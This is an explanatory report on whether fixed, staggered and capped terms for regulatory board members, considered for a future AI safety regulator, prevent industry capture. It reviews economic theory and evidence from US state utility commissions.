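# Staggered and capped terms for AI safety regulators and the evidence on preventing capture

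## How terms of office could affect capture

Many countries put an industry under a regulatory board instead of a minister. The members decide by vote, serve terms set by statute, and often have some protection from dismissal by the politicians who chose them. The US Congress began creating bodies with fixed and staggered terms in the 1880s, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*. Such boards now oversee electricity prices, broadcasting and banks, and several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would add one for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

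A legislature creating a five-member AI board must decide how long members serve, whether their terms end together or in different years, whether they can serve again, and on what grounds they can be dismissed early. Barkow (2010) observes in *Insulating Agencies* that designers of independent agencies often hope insulation will protect the public against interest groups, but that the conventional legal approach to such agencies largely ignores this reason for creating them. Whether insulation provides that protection is an empirical question, but it helps to know first why terms of office might affect how a board treats the companies it regulates.

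### Capture by industry, control by politicians

Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense. The modern version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads, and where farmers owned many trucks. They also allowed heavier trucks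 where the roads were good, as a legislature that favored neither industry would have done.

Few scholars now hold the strongest form of the claim. The conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume from the Tobin Project, treats capture as a matter of degree and suggests that fully captured regulators are probably rare.

Stigler's theory also implies a limit on what terms of office could achieve. In his account, a political party gives an industry the regulation it wants in exchange for votes and resources. If frontier developers shape the statute, the board will administer a law that already suits them, however its members' terms are arranged. Stigler thought it pointless to preach to commissioners. He wrote that a different commission would require different political support and a way of rewarding commissioners that was unrelated to their services to the regulated carriers. Rules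 about terms fall under the second condition because they govern part of what a commissioner stands to gain or lose.

Control by politicians is a separate danger from capture by industry. A president may press a board to go easy on a favoured company, punish a disfavoured one, or hold prices down before an election. Scholars who call a regulator independent usually mean that it is safe from this pressure. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) defines independence as the degree of insulation from the direction of elected officials. It distinguishes legal independence, which is set out in statute, from actual independence, which is inferred from evidence such as how often the head of an agency changes. Both measure distance from politicians, so a board could score perfectly on either and still do whatever the industry wanted. The paper lists capture among the possible drawbacks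 of independence.

Political interference and industry capture overlap, because companies lobby politicians who then pressure regulators. Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* even counts undue political influence as a mode of capture. But using one word for both makes it hard to see that a rule weakening a president's hold on a board may strengthen a company's.

### What the different rules do

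A fixed term is a period of office set by law, such as five years. Staggered terms expire in different years, so that nobody replaces the whole board at once. A member who serves a non-renewable term cannot be reappointed. Capped tenure, or a term limit, is looser because the law limits total years or the number of terms, so a member might serve two five-year terms before having to leave. For-cause removal means a member can lose the post early only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. A holdover is a member who stays on after the term expires until a successor arrives.

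Legislatures can combine fixed terms, staggering, reappointment limits and for-cause protection almost freely. A board's fixed terms can all end on the same day, or they can be staggered with no limit on reappointment. A member with a fixed term but no for-cause protection can be removed early without cause, while an official with for-cause protection but no fixed term could stay for life. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2025) quotes a finding by the legal scholars Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz that the US agencies everyone calls independent have no single feature in common. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) describes independence as a bundle of features, including fixed terms and removal limits, that absorb more or less political pressure.

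A member who stays in office after their term expires, known as a holdover, serves only until the president chooses to replace them. If the law bans reappointment but lets members hold over indefinitely, a president can give a member an informal second term by not nominating a successor.

### Three routes from terms to capture

Terms of office could matter, first, because relationships deepen over time. The classic argument is in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), which models an organisation with three levels: a principal at the top, an agent at the bottom who does the work, and a supervisor between them who can see things about the agent that the principal cannot. In one example, the supervisor is a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the principal can observe every payment, the principal can easily get the truth by paying the engineer a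 flat wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and making the worker's pay depend on the engineer's report.

This breaks down once the worker can secretly do favours for the engineer, because the two are then better off if the report understates the faults and they share the gain. Tirole gives regulators that become too sympathetic to their industry as one example. The favours are seldom cash, because cash could be used as evidence. They may be cooperation, goodwill or, in his example from defence procurement, jobs for the civil servants a contractor has dealt with. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it depends heavily on the two sides expecting to meet again, and it becomes easier to keep the longer the relationship lasts. He concludes that organisations may want to keep these relationships fairly short, and that making supervisors switch agents often can help curb hidden favours. In *The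 Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) later built a full model in which capture grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group.

Term lengths and caps on tenure directly limit the long relationships through which capture can develop. The drawback is a loss of knowledge, since economists before Tirole had argued that long relationships improve a supervisor's information, and he does not dispute this. His remedy also applies imperfectly to a board. Term limits remove commissioners, but the staff who inspect the companies and draft the decisions may stay for decades and keep their relationships with those companies.

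Staggering terms limits how many long-serving members a board has at once. On a five-member board with five-year terms, one expiry a year and no reappointments, only two members at any moment have served more than three years. If all five terms ended together, the whole board would be past the three-year mark for two years in every five. A company that needed three years to win a member's trust would never have the trust of a majority of the staggered board, but there would always be somebody on the board who knew it well.

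The wish to be reappointed is a second route to capture, because companies can influence the politicians who make reappointments. A company can lobby the president or governor, or complain loudly enough that a member looks like a liability. In Stigler's account, politicians face the same pressure, since an industry that a representative refuses will work to elect a more pliable successor. Acemoglu, in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, shows that a monitor and the party it monitors can collude without side payments. The monitor must expect future gains from staying in the relationship, and the other party must be able to affect those gains and credibly threaten to do so. A commissioner who hopes for a second term and faces a developer with friends in the president's office would fit these conditions. So would the milder case of regulators who avoid decisions likely to draw public criticism,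 which Clare Leaver models and the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* contrasts with Stigler's model.

A ban on reappointment prevents the prospect of another term from influencing members, except for holdovers who stay on after their terms expire. A two-term cap does this only for members in their second term. During a term, for-cause removal protections prevent a politician from dismissing a member without cause on behalf of an annoyed company, but they protect captured members equally.

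Capture can also work through a regulator's next job. The movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, in either direction, is called the revolving door. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm might prefer a job offer to a bribe. In its model, a firm that lasts indefinitely faces an endless series of regulators who each serve briefly. These regulators can't sue if the firm breaks a promise, but hiring is public, so when the firm hires a lenient former regulator, the successors can see that it rewards leniency without being told. The scheme works if the firm is patient enough and deals with the agency often enough.

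In the model, every regulator is short-lived and capture happens anyway, which is a problem for the argument from relationships. Short terms break up friendships, but they also send more people looking for work. Banning reappointment has the same side effect, because members know from the first day that their next salary must come from elsewhere, and regulated companies are among the employers that most value their experience. The strength of this effect depends on the length of the term, since someone who leaves after fourteen years may well be retiring.

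Unlike rules about terms, a cooling-off period acts on the job offer itself by barring a former official from certain jobs and from lobbying for some time after leaving. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer restrictions that depend on conduct, which would bar a regulator who reported nothing against the firm but not one who did. Such a rule suits their model, where each regulator's job is to report evidence, but it would be harder to write for a board member who casts hundreds of votes.

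The prospect of a later job in industry can also discourage capture, if firms want to hire people who have shown skill. De Chiara and Schwarz review empirical evidence for both effects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined, and that those patents received fewer citations. Elisabeth Kempf, by contrast, found that more accurate credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to move to the banks whose securities they had rated.

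### Why a durable regulator may be worth more to capture

Long, protected terms could also make capture easier by insulating regulators from politicians. In *Regulatory Inertia* (2003), the economists Antoine Faure-Grimaud and David Martimort argue that this independence gives a regulator and an interest group more opportunities to collude, which makes deterring capture more costly for the government of the day.

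*Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007) compares a regulator who belongs to the governing party and leaves whenever power changes hands with one who stays whoever wins. A firm can strike a deal with the partisan regulator only after the election, because nobody knows beforehand who will hold the post. With the independent regulator, it can also strike a deal before the election that covers whichever party comes in. Larger bribes are disproportionately costly in the model, possibly because they are easier to detect, so the independent regulator gains by spreading them more evenly across the possible election results. This makes more deals possible, and preventing them costs the public more.

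In the two economists' model, independence is still worthwhile because it steadies policy that would otherwise swing with each election, and this benefit outweighs the added harm from capture. That result depends on the model's assumptions. The underlying problem carries over to the AI board, since the security that lets a member ignore a new president also lets a bargain with a company outlast the old president. The economists note that real boards with staggered terms fall between the model's two extremes.

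In *Regulatory independence may limit electoral holdup but entrench capture* (2024), Arthur Schram and Aljaž Ule tested a related idea in the laboratory. They put participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, into groups of six, with one playing a company that could make an irreversible investment, two playing politicians, and three playing consumers with votes. Over nine rounds, the consumers elected a politician to set the company's price. In some groups the politicians earned more when consumers did well, and in others (the captured ones) they earned more when the company did well. The experimenters also varied whether each winner could change the price or the first winner fixed it for all nine rounds.

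When the politicians' interests lay with consumers, voters had been pushing prices too low for the company to recover an investment. Fixing the price raised it toward the efficient level, although the effect on investment was not statistically significant. When the politicians' interests lay with the company, fixing the price made it more than 80% higher, since voters could no longer push it down.

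Only 18 groups played the captured version, and its "independence" was total, in that nobody could revisit the decision. No commissioner has that much independence. The experimenters also assigned capture at the start, so the result is about how permanence preserves existing capture. The claim that permanence attracts capture still has only theoretical support here.

### The arithmetic of staggering

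The protection that staggered terms give depends partly on how many seats one president can fill. The following examples assume that every member serves a full term and that terms end at even intervals. On a board with five seats and five-year terms, one term ends each year, so a president who serves four years would fill four seats and would have appointed a majority by the end of the third year. The US Federal Reserve Board has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so one term ends every two years and the same president would fill two seats.

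If a term lasts *T* years and a presidency lasts *P*, the president fills *P*/*T* of the seats, rounded to a whole number, for any *P* up to *T*. That share is 4/5 in the first case and 4/14, or 2/7, in the second. Adding seats without lengthening terms hardly changes the share, so on a board of seven with five-year terms, the president would still fill five or six seats. The table shows how many seats the president would fill under four schedules.

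| Seats | Term | One expiry every | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 1 year | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 years | 1 year | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 years | 2 years | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 2 | 4 |

Staggering terms does not change the average number of seats a president fills. With staggered five-year terms on a five-seat board, a four-year president fills four seats. If all five terms ended on the same day, and that day fell at random relative to elections, the president would fill all five seats four times in five and none the fifth time, which also averages four. Staggering makes the number of appointments predictable and prevents the whole board from leaving at once and taking its experience with it. To keep a one-term president from appointing a majority, terms on a five-seat board would have to be lengthened to ten years.

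The same calculation shows how long a bad appointment can last. On the first board in the table, a member captured by a developer is gone within five years, and a new president can appoint enough members to outvote a captured majority within three. On the last board, a captured member may serve for fourteen years, and a president who inherits four such members out of seven could wait more than six years to replace the first of them if they hold the newest terms.

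These figures assume that members serve full terms. When members resign early, the president has more seats to fill. If members of the fourteen-year board left after seven years on average, a president would fill about four seats in a four-year term instead of two. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) found that US commissioners have been leaving sooner. The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal also bear on how many vacancies a president can create.

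## Term length and rate reviews at US state utility commissions

US state public utility commissions regulate the prices and service of electricity, gas, water and telephone companies. The commissions do similar work under different rules about terms, and some states have changed their rules, so researchers can compare how commissioners with long and short terms treat similar companies. The economist Clare Leaver used electric utilities to test whether longer terms lead to capture, first in a working paper, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007), and then in a later version published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* (Leaver, 2009). She found that where commissioners had longer terms, utilities faced more price reviews and households paid less for electricity, contrary to the argument that long relationships make regulators lenient.

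*Squawk and Capture* (Leaver, 2001) compared term lengths in 1962 and 1997 in the 34 states with appointed utility commissioners. Ten states had shorter terms in 1997, in some cases by as much as five years, and none had longer ones. A common justification for short terms was that they limit capture. The British government gave that reason when it replaced the single regulator of the National Lottery with a commission whose chair would serve for 12 months.

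### Why opening a review is the tough choice

A commission lets a privately owned utility collect enough revenue to cover its reasonable operating expenses and a fair return on its assets. The formula is *R* = *O* + *rA*, where *R* is the allowed revenue, *O* is operating expenses, *r* is the rate of return and *A* is the value of the assets after depreciation. *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024) describes commissions that still work this way. Commissioners set these amounts in a formal proceeding called a rate review, and the resulting prices generally stay in force until the next review.

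Either the utility or the commission can start a review. The utility proposes a recent 12-month period as the basis for estimating its costs. The utility, the commission's staff and outside parties such as consumer groups then submit evidence. An administrative law judge recommends a decision, and the commissioners accept or change it. The review can take a year or more, and the utility can appeal the outcome.

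Suppose a commission allows a utility $1 billion a year in revenue, to cover $600 million in expenses and a 10% return on $4 billion of assets. If expenses rise to $650 million, the utility earns $50 million less a year and will soon ask for a review. If they fall to $550 million, the utility keeps an extra $50 million a year until someone opens a review. Customers then depend on the commission to act, so Leaver treats opening a review when costs fall as the tough choice and doing nothing as the generous one. But a review takes time and money, so it serves the public only if the utility is overcharging by more than the review costs, and the commission cannot see the utility's costs clearly beforehand.

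Joskow (1974) argued in *Inflation and Environmental Concern* that commissions try to minimise conflict and that utilities trigger rate reviews by seeking higher prices. He expected "virtually no" reviews when average costs were falling. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, summarises his reasoning that regulators cared more about the price of electricity than about the utility's return, so they left a profitable company alone as long as its prices were not rising.

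George Hilton suggested in 1972 that commissioners avoided alienating the regulated industry because it was an obvious place to look for their next job. Their terms were limited but usually longer than the governor's, so they could not count on reappointment. Hilton called the result "minimal squawk" behaviour, meaning decisions made to keep interest groups quiet. Leaver kept the phrase but thought legislation had largely closed the direct route from a commission to a utility, so the regulators in her account want a good reputation among professional peers and future employers of any kind.

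### How fear of criticism makes regulators generous

Leaver's model has a regulator, a utility and an evaluator, who represents those peers and employers. The utility's costs are either low or high, and only the utility knows which. The regulator has imperfect evidence about costs, and able regulators read it correctly more often than less able ones. The evaluator does not know how able a regulator is, but the regulator does. Regulators want both to make the right decision and to appear able to the evaluator.

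The utility can "squawk", which means publicising whether a decision was right. Its best policy is to expose mistakes in tough decisions and keep silent about generous ones. The evaluator can therefore infer that a tough decision was correct if the utility doesn't complain, but learns nothing about the quality of a generous one. A frontier developer could use the same tactic against an AI regulator, by publicising a needless delay to a safe model and saying nothing when the regulator approves a risky one.

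Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on reputations. Suppose half of all regulators are able, and that able regulators read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%. If all of them follow the evidence, an evaluator who sees a correct tough decision should put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6). If the utility exposes a tough decision as a mistake, the chance drops to 20%. After a generous decision, it stays at 50%.

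Now suppose the evidence points to low costs, so opening a review is probably the right choice. Able regulators who open one can expect an average rating of 56% from the evaluator, compared with 50% if they do nothing. Less able regulators can expect only 44%, because they are wrong more often. Opening a review would therefore lower their expected rating by six points, and if they care enough about their reputation, they won't open one even though they believe they should.

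Less able regulators cannot always hide by avoiding rate reviews. If they never opened one, opening a review would show that a regulator was able, so they would want to open some too. In equilibrium, they sometimes follow the evidence and sometimes play safe by not opening a review, while able regulators always follow the evidence. The bias comes from the utility's selective publicity. In the model, it disappears if the utility publicises the quality of every decision or of none, and it reverses if someone publicises only the mistakes in generous decisions.

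Term length affects how much reputation matters. Leaver assumes that satisfaction from a good decision lasts while the regulator is in office and that a good reputation pays off every year afterwards. A longer term therefore means more years of satisfaction and a longer wait for the reputational reward. With a term of *T* years and an interest rate of *i*, the weight on reputation relative to making a good decision is:

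δ = 1 / ((1 + *i*)^(*T* + 1) − 1)

At 5% interest, the weight is about 3.6 for a four-year term, 2.5 for a six-year term and 0.9 for a fourteen-year term. The formula implies that the weight more than doubled, from 1.4 to 2.9, when Pennsylvania cut its commissioners' terms from ten years to five in 1986.

In the example above, suppose that a year of satisfaction from a good decision is worth as much as a year of perfect reputation. Less able regulators start to play safe once the weight on reputation passes 3.3, so those with four-year terms would play safe and those with six-year terms would not. But even with four-year terms, they would ignore evidence of low costs only about one time in a hundred, because toughness quickly looks more impressive as they play safe more often. A wider gap in ability makes the bias larger. The model clearly predicts the direction of term length's effect, but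 gives no particular reason to expect a large effect.

### A rival model with bribes

To test this account against capture, Leaver altered the model so that regulators can take bribes. They are all equally able and none cares about reputation, but they differ in how much they value a good decision. The utility promises to bribe regulators who are generous when its costs are low. Those who place little value on good decisions accept and are always generous, and the rest follow the evidence. Like the favours in Tirole's account, the bribe need not be cash.

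In this version, a bribe costs the utility more than the regulator receives. Leaver assumes this extra cost falls as terms get longer, citing Tirole's argument that hidden bargains are easier to keep in a lasting relationship. Longer terms then lead to larger bribes and fewer reviews.

In both models, term length makes no difference when the commission has evidence of high costs, because it would not open a review anyway. When costs fall, commissions with longer terms should open more reviews if regulators fear criticism, but fewer if they take bribes.

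Leaver could not observe commissioners' concern for reputation or the cost of hidden favours, so the comparison uses the legal length of a term as a proxy for both. The Cicero Institute doubts that either follows term length so closely. A short term leaves less time to receive favours, which might make each one more valuable to the commissioner. A short term might also make commissioners care less about their reputation with some audiences and more about their reputation with others, including the utility.

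### What happened when states shortened terms

Leaver followed 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990, choosing companies that each served households in a single state. Throughout the period, commissioners had six-year terms in 23 of the states, eight-year terms in North Carolina, and four-year terms in ten. The remaining five states changed their rules. Four of them ended the decade with shorter terms, and the average across all five fell from 6.6 years to 4.8.

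Her simplest test compares the five states with the 24 that kept long terms. The table gives the share of utilities that faced a new rate review in the first and last years.

| States | 1982 | 1990 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that changed terms | 63.6% | 4.6% | −59.0 points |
| 24 that kept long terms | 57.1% | 24.5% | −32.6 points |

Reviews became rarer in both groups of states, but the drop was 26.4 percentage points larger in the states that changed terms. Leaver's difference-in-differences estimate has a standard error of 14.6 points, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 55 points. The two groups looked similar in 1982 on most of what she measured, though they differed in average income and in whether commissioners were appointed or elected.

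The comparison also rests on few utilities. The percentages correspond to a fall from 14 to 1 among the 22 utilities in the first group, and from 28 to 12 among the 49 in the second. The standard error is what these counts would give if every utility were an independent case. But utilities in the same state are regulated by the same commission, so one commission's habits could affect several of them at once. Because the first group has only five commissions, the standard error probably understates the real uncertainty.

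Leaver also compared the years before and after each cut in term length, adding six states that had shortened terms before 1982. The share of utilities under review dropped by about 20 percentage points at the time of the cut and changed little before or after. However, this comparison has no control group, and reviews were also falling in states that did not change their terms.

Her main estimates use all 39 states and adjust for the utility's finances, its past reviews, and the state's politics and other rules for commissioners. Raising the term from five years to six increased the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points for utilities whose expenses had fallen the most and zero for those whose expenses had risen the most, the pattern that fear of criticism would produce. But in the invented example above, going from four years to six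 raises the chance of a tough decision by only half a point when the evidence shows low costs, so fear of criticism may not be the whole cause, even if the gap in ability is much wider than in the example.

These estimates rely mostly on comparisons between states, which may differ in ways Leaver could not measure. When she compared each utility only with itself over time, the extra effect of longer terms in years of falling costs was no longer statistically significant. The effect reappeared when she used a method that also accounted for past reviews and for the possibility that reviews influence costs.

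An extra year of term length was associated with a fall of 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour in residential electricity prices. Leaver calculated that this would save the average household $20.50 a year, but that figure looks too high. It assumes that a household used 105 million British thermal units of electricity a year, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. A typical American home uses around a third of that, and the 105 million figure looks like household use of all fuels combined. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7.

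The article published in the *American Economic Review* reaches the same conclusions. Its abstract reports that the data reject the capture hypothesis and that longer terms were associated with more reviews and lower bills. The Cicero Institute, working from the published article, gives the same 26-point estimate. The figures of 6 points and $20.50 come from the working paper. Two sentences near the end of that paper mistakenly reverse the results, but its introduction and regressions agree with the published abstract, as does an earlier version of the study, Leaver (2002).

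### Who started the reviews

Leaver wanted to measure how often commissions opened reviews, but her yearbooks did not consistently record whether a utility or a commission had filed, so she counted every review. This is the study's most serious weakness, because a utility's request for higher prices is little evidence of its regulator's courage.

Figures in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) suggest that utilities' requests for higher rates dominated the period. The paper covers rate reviews for 190 utilities in 48 states. Between 1982 and 1990, commissions raised rates 504 times and cut them 90 times. In 1982, the starting point for Leaver's comparison, they raised rates 118 times and never cut them. Utilities have no reason to ask for a cut, and commissions have little reason to propose an increase, so nearly all the reviews that year probably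 came from utilities that wanted more money.

The larger drop in the five states may therefore mean that utilities there stopped asking for increases sooner, perhaps because their costs eased earlier or they had finished building expensive power stations. Either could be unrelated to term length. Fremeth and Holburn's counts would miss a review that a commission opened and closed without changing rates, but such cases would have to be very common to change the overall pattern.

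Leaver used prices to check whether longer terms had led utilities to request more increases. If they had, customers should have paid more, but they paid less. This is good evidence that commissioners with longer terms were not softer on utilities. It is weaker evidence that they opened more reviews, because prices would also be lower if those commissioners granted less of what utilities asked for. The price estimate was about the same size when Leaver compared each utility only with itself, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

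### Experience as another explanation

Commissioners with longer terms may be tougher on utilities because they know more. A new commissioner has to learn how a utility's accounts work before challenging them, and short terms mean more new commissioners. Leaver acknowledged this possibility and said that whether her results showed fear of criticism at all was a "thornier question".

Fremeth and Holburn found direct evidence that experience matters. Commissioners in their data had served for 3.9 years on average. When average experience was 2.8 years higher, the chance of a rate cut in a given year rose by 1.9 percentage points and the chance of an increase fell by 2.3 points. Cuts happened in only about 5% of cases, so a rise of 1.9 points is substantial. Commissions with more staff relative to the state's population also cut rates more often. They argue that a commission needs evidence to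 justify a cut in court, and that knowledgeable commissioners can assemble it more easily.

They too could not see who had started each review, but they could tell increases from cuts, so their measure of toughness is better than Leaver's. But they measured experience as the time commissioners had actually served, and a commissioner who keeps rates down may stay longer by pleasing voters or the governor. Some of the link between experience and low rates could therefore run in reverse.

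Leaver gave two replies to the argument from experience. First, reviews dropped as soon as terms were cut, even though sitting commissioners kept the experience they had, but this comparison lacks a control group. Second, the extra effect of term length in years of falling costs became stronger when she controlled for experience, using the number of reviews a commission had recently handled as a rough measure. Leaver thought a cleaner test would follow individual commissioners and compare those with equal experience but different amounts of time left in office.

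Whichever explanation is right, neither study found that commissioners became more lenient over time. Fremeth and Holburn's results also count against Joskow's prediction for the years after 1980. When interest rates had fallen by about 2.4 percentage points since a utility's last review, the yearly chance of a cut in the utility's rates rose by 3.7 points. An equal rise in interest rates made an increase 4.8 points more likely. Commissions were therefore somewhat slower to cut rates than utilities were to seek increases, but they did act, and cuts outnumbered increases every year from 1996 to 2000.

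Some observers still suspect that commissions are passive. The Wall Street Journal's *Utilities Have a High-Wire Act Ahead* (2022) suggested that low natural gas prices might have helped utilities persuade regulators to keep approving attractive returns while the cost of capital was falling.

### Which terms and which kinds of capture

Leaver compared terms of different lengths, but commissioners could often be reappointed, and her model leaves reappointment out. A short term also brings the reappointment decision closer, so a commissioner with a four-year term may avoid a public fight with a utility to please the governor rather than a future employer. A ban on second terms would remove the first motive but could strengthen the second, and Leaver's data cannot separate the two.

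Leaver's results also do not address staggered terms. Her model assumes that the commission's chair decides alone, and the data do not compare staggered boards with boards whose terms end together. Nearly all the terms she studied were between four and ten years, and most were four or six. She warned against reading the results as a case for "jobs for life". If regulators can be both bribed and shamed, longer terms might help up to a point and then do harm. The evidence gives a legislature no reason to prefer four-year terms to six-year terms as a protection against capture, but it does not extend to fourteen-year terms.

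Leaver rejected a particular model of capture, in which utilities buy generosity and longer terms make buying it cheaper. Capture can take other forms, and "minimal squawk" behaviour may be one of them. A commission that ignores a utility's falling costs to avoid criticism leaves customers overpaying, just as a bribed one would. Leaver herself treated this as capture in 2001, when she asked whether governments that shortened terms were "replacing one source of regulatory capture with another". If capture means that decisions serve the utility, whatever the regulator's motive, her results suggest that longer terms reduced it.

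The Cicero Institute also treats the two theories as complementary. Large companies can complain, litigate and lobby more than small ones, and they can do more for a commissioner's later career, so threats and rewards tend to come from the same companies. The Institute argues that a fuller test of capture would examine whether changes in term length affect large and small utilities differently. Fremeth and Holburn ran a similar test using commissioners' actual experience instead of term length. They found that experience did more to bring about rate cuts in states where one utility dominated electricity sales. If long service made commissioners friendlier to powerful companies, experience should have led to fewer cuts in those states. However, the result was significant only for utilities with a middling share of sales.

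To change who complains, Leaver favoured subsidies for consumer forums that could expose overly generous decisions, and independent audits that would publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. She also thought older career civil servants might worry less about their reputations than mid-career professionals.

Consumer groups have difficulty pressing for rate cuts, though, because outsiders have little information about a utility's costs when those costs fall and nobody opens a review. When a utility asks for an increase, it has to disclose its costs, and opponents can challenge the figures. In Fremeth and Holburn's data, states with an official consumer advocate were about 10 percentage points less likely to grant a rate increase in a given year, but the advocates had no statistically significant effect on rate cuts.

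## Reappointment, term limits and later jobs of utility commissioners

In most states, a utility commissioner whose term ends can serve again if the governor or the voters agree. Hauge, Jamison and Prieger (2011), in *Oust the Louse*, followed every state utility commissioner in office between 1970 and 2005, a total of 1,164 people and 1,816 terms. About 22% left before their terms expired, and 49% of those who could have served another term did not.

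Hauge and colleagues asked whether commissioners lose office for allowing high prices. If they do, banning reappointment would remove the influence companies gain by lobbying whoever reappoints commissioners, but it would also remove a penalty that protects customers.

### Losing office over high prices

In a model by the economist Timothy Besley, a regulator can serve two periods, and the governor or the voters decide after the first whether to keep the regulator. Some regulators want prices to follow costs, as the governor and voters do. Others gain something from higher prices, such as a better chance of a job with the utility. These regulators may still hold prices down in the first period if another term is worth more to them than that gain. In the second period they have no further term to lose, so they raise prices. Under a non-renewable term, they have no further term to lose from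 the start, so they raise prices immediately.

To test this, Hauge and colleagues estimated a hazard rate, which is the rate at which commissioners leave at a given point in a term, among those still in office:

*h*(*t*) = *p* · exp(*xβ*) · *t*^(*p* − 1)

Here *t* is the time served in the term, *x* stands for measures such as electricity prices, *β* for their effects, and *p* for how the risk of leaving changes over the term. The estimate of *p* is about 1.6, which makes the rate of leaving 2.3 times as high four years into a term as one year in. This may be because each decision adds to the record that a governor or voter can object to.

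Where residential prices, adjusted for fuel costs, were 10% higher, commissioners left mid-term at a rate about 7.5% higher. Industrial prices had a stronger effect, and when the estimate included both prices, only the industrial one was statistically significant. Large industrial customers are few, have a lot at stake and can organise easily. Some of the pressure that seems to come from the public may therefore come from these companies.

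Higher prices also made commissioners less likely to serve another term. The paper reports a drop of 21 percentage points for each 1% increase in price, but this looks like a mistake, because the figure fits a one-unit change in the logarithm of the price. On that reading, a 10% higher price lowers the chance of serving again by about two percentage points.

Political ties had larger effects than a price change of that size. Commissioners were 17 percentage points more likely to serve again if the governor had not changed since their term began, and appointed commissioners were 14 percentage points less likely to serve again than elected ones. Mid-term departures were 46% more frequent where the governor could remove commissioners without a trial or the legislature's agreement. They were 24% less frequent on commissions with five or more members, where each member carries less of the blame.

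Some attempts to oust commissioners are public, as in 2006, when Maryland's legislature tried to remove all of the state's commissioners by dissolving the commission after a decision that greatly raised electricity prices. But the data do not show why a commissioner left, so retirements, deaths and better job offers all count as possible ousting. The estimates also rely on differences between states in the same region. When Hauge and colleagues compared each state only with itself, none of the political measures remained significant for mid-term departures, although the estimates for reappointment kept the same direction. As a check, they also ran the price test on 609 university regents in ten states, because regents' time in office should not depend on electricity prices. They found no significant effect.

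Later commissioners seem to have responded to earlier departures by keeping prices lower. Hauge and colleagues kept a running total of past departures in each state, giving less weight to older ones, and compared it with later prices. In the simplest estimate, one more departure was associated with a 2.2% lower price the next year. The estimate fell to less than half of that when they allowed for lasting differences between states, and rose to 3.1% when they also allowed for changes over time that affected all states.

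### What a ban on reappointment would remove

Lower prices are not always good for the public. A utility that cannot recover the cost of one power station may not build the next. The voters in Schram and Ule's experiment pushed prices too low when they could. *PSC Organizational Structure*, Nowakowski's staff paper for Montana's legislature, describes a 1995 study that found lower bond ratings for utilities in states with elected commissioners, mainly because those commissioners favoured consumers.

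Elections are the most direct way for the public to punish a regulator, but research on their effects conflicts. Besley and Stephen Coate compared 40 states from 1960 to 1997 and found that residential electricity cost about $60 less per household, in 1992 dollars, where voters elected the regulators. But Nowakowski also cites Heather Campbell, who found in 1998 that elected commissioners generally allowed utilities more profit. Campbell's explanation was that most people who take an informed interest in these elections are industry insiders.

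The effect of a ban on reappointment therefore depends on whose wishes the governor or the electorate would otherwise enforce. Electricity customers see the price on every bill, so a governor has a reason to punish commissioners who raise it. Few voters could tell whether an AI regulator had demanded enough safety testing, at least before an accident, but a developer would know at once that the regulator had delayed its product. The public may thus be less able to punish members of an AI board than utility commissioners, and so would lose less from a ban on reappointment.

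Arizona tried a rule close to a non-renewable term and then dropped it. From 1992 to 2000, its utility commissioners served six-year terms and could not serve two in a row. In 2000, voters approved four-year terms with one possible re-election and enlarged the commission from three members to five. According to Nowakowski, the aim was to make the commission more stable and solve past problems with open-meeting rules. The change raised the limit on consecutive service only from six years to eight, but it gave first-term commissioners a reason to care about the voters again.

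### Laws on later jobs

Rules about later jobs matter more when commissioners cannot serve again. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) tested whether state laws restricting those jobs lowered electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. Because states adopted the laws in different years, Law and Long could compare states that had just adopted one with states that had not. The laws covered state employees in general and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably did not pass them because of electricity prices.

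A simple comparison of prices before and after adoption showed no significant change for residential, commercial or industrial customers. When Law and Long estimated the effect for each year separately, industrial prices were 5 to 9% lower in the first four years after adoption, and then the effect disappeared. Residential and commercial prices did not change significantly in any of those years.

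Even the temporary drop may be smaller than it looks. The estimates use the period more than five years before adoption as their baseline. Industrial prices were already about 4% below that baseline in the year before adoption, though the gap was not statistically significant. Measured from that year, prices fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because commissions eventually have to let utilities pass on rising costs. Utilities may also have turned to other kinds of influence, such as campaign contributions and heavier lobbying. One possible reason only industrial customers gained is that the laws did not stop them from hiring former commissioners. Closing off jobs with utilities may have given commissioners more reason to please industrial customers instead.

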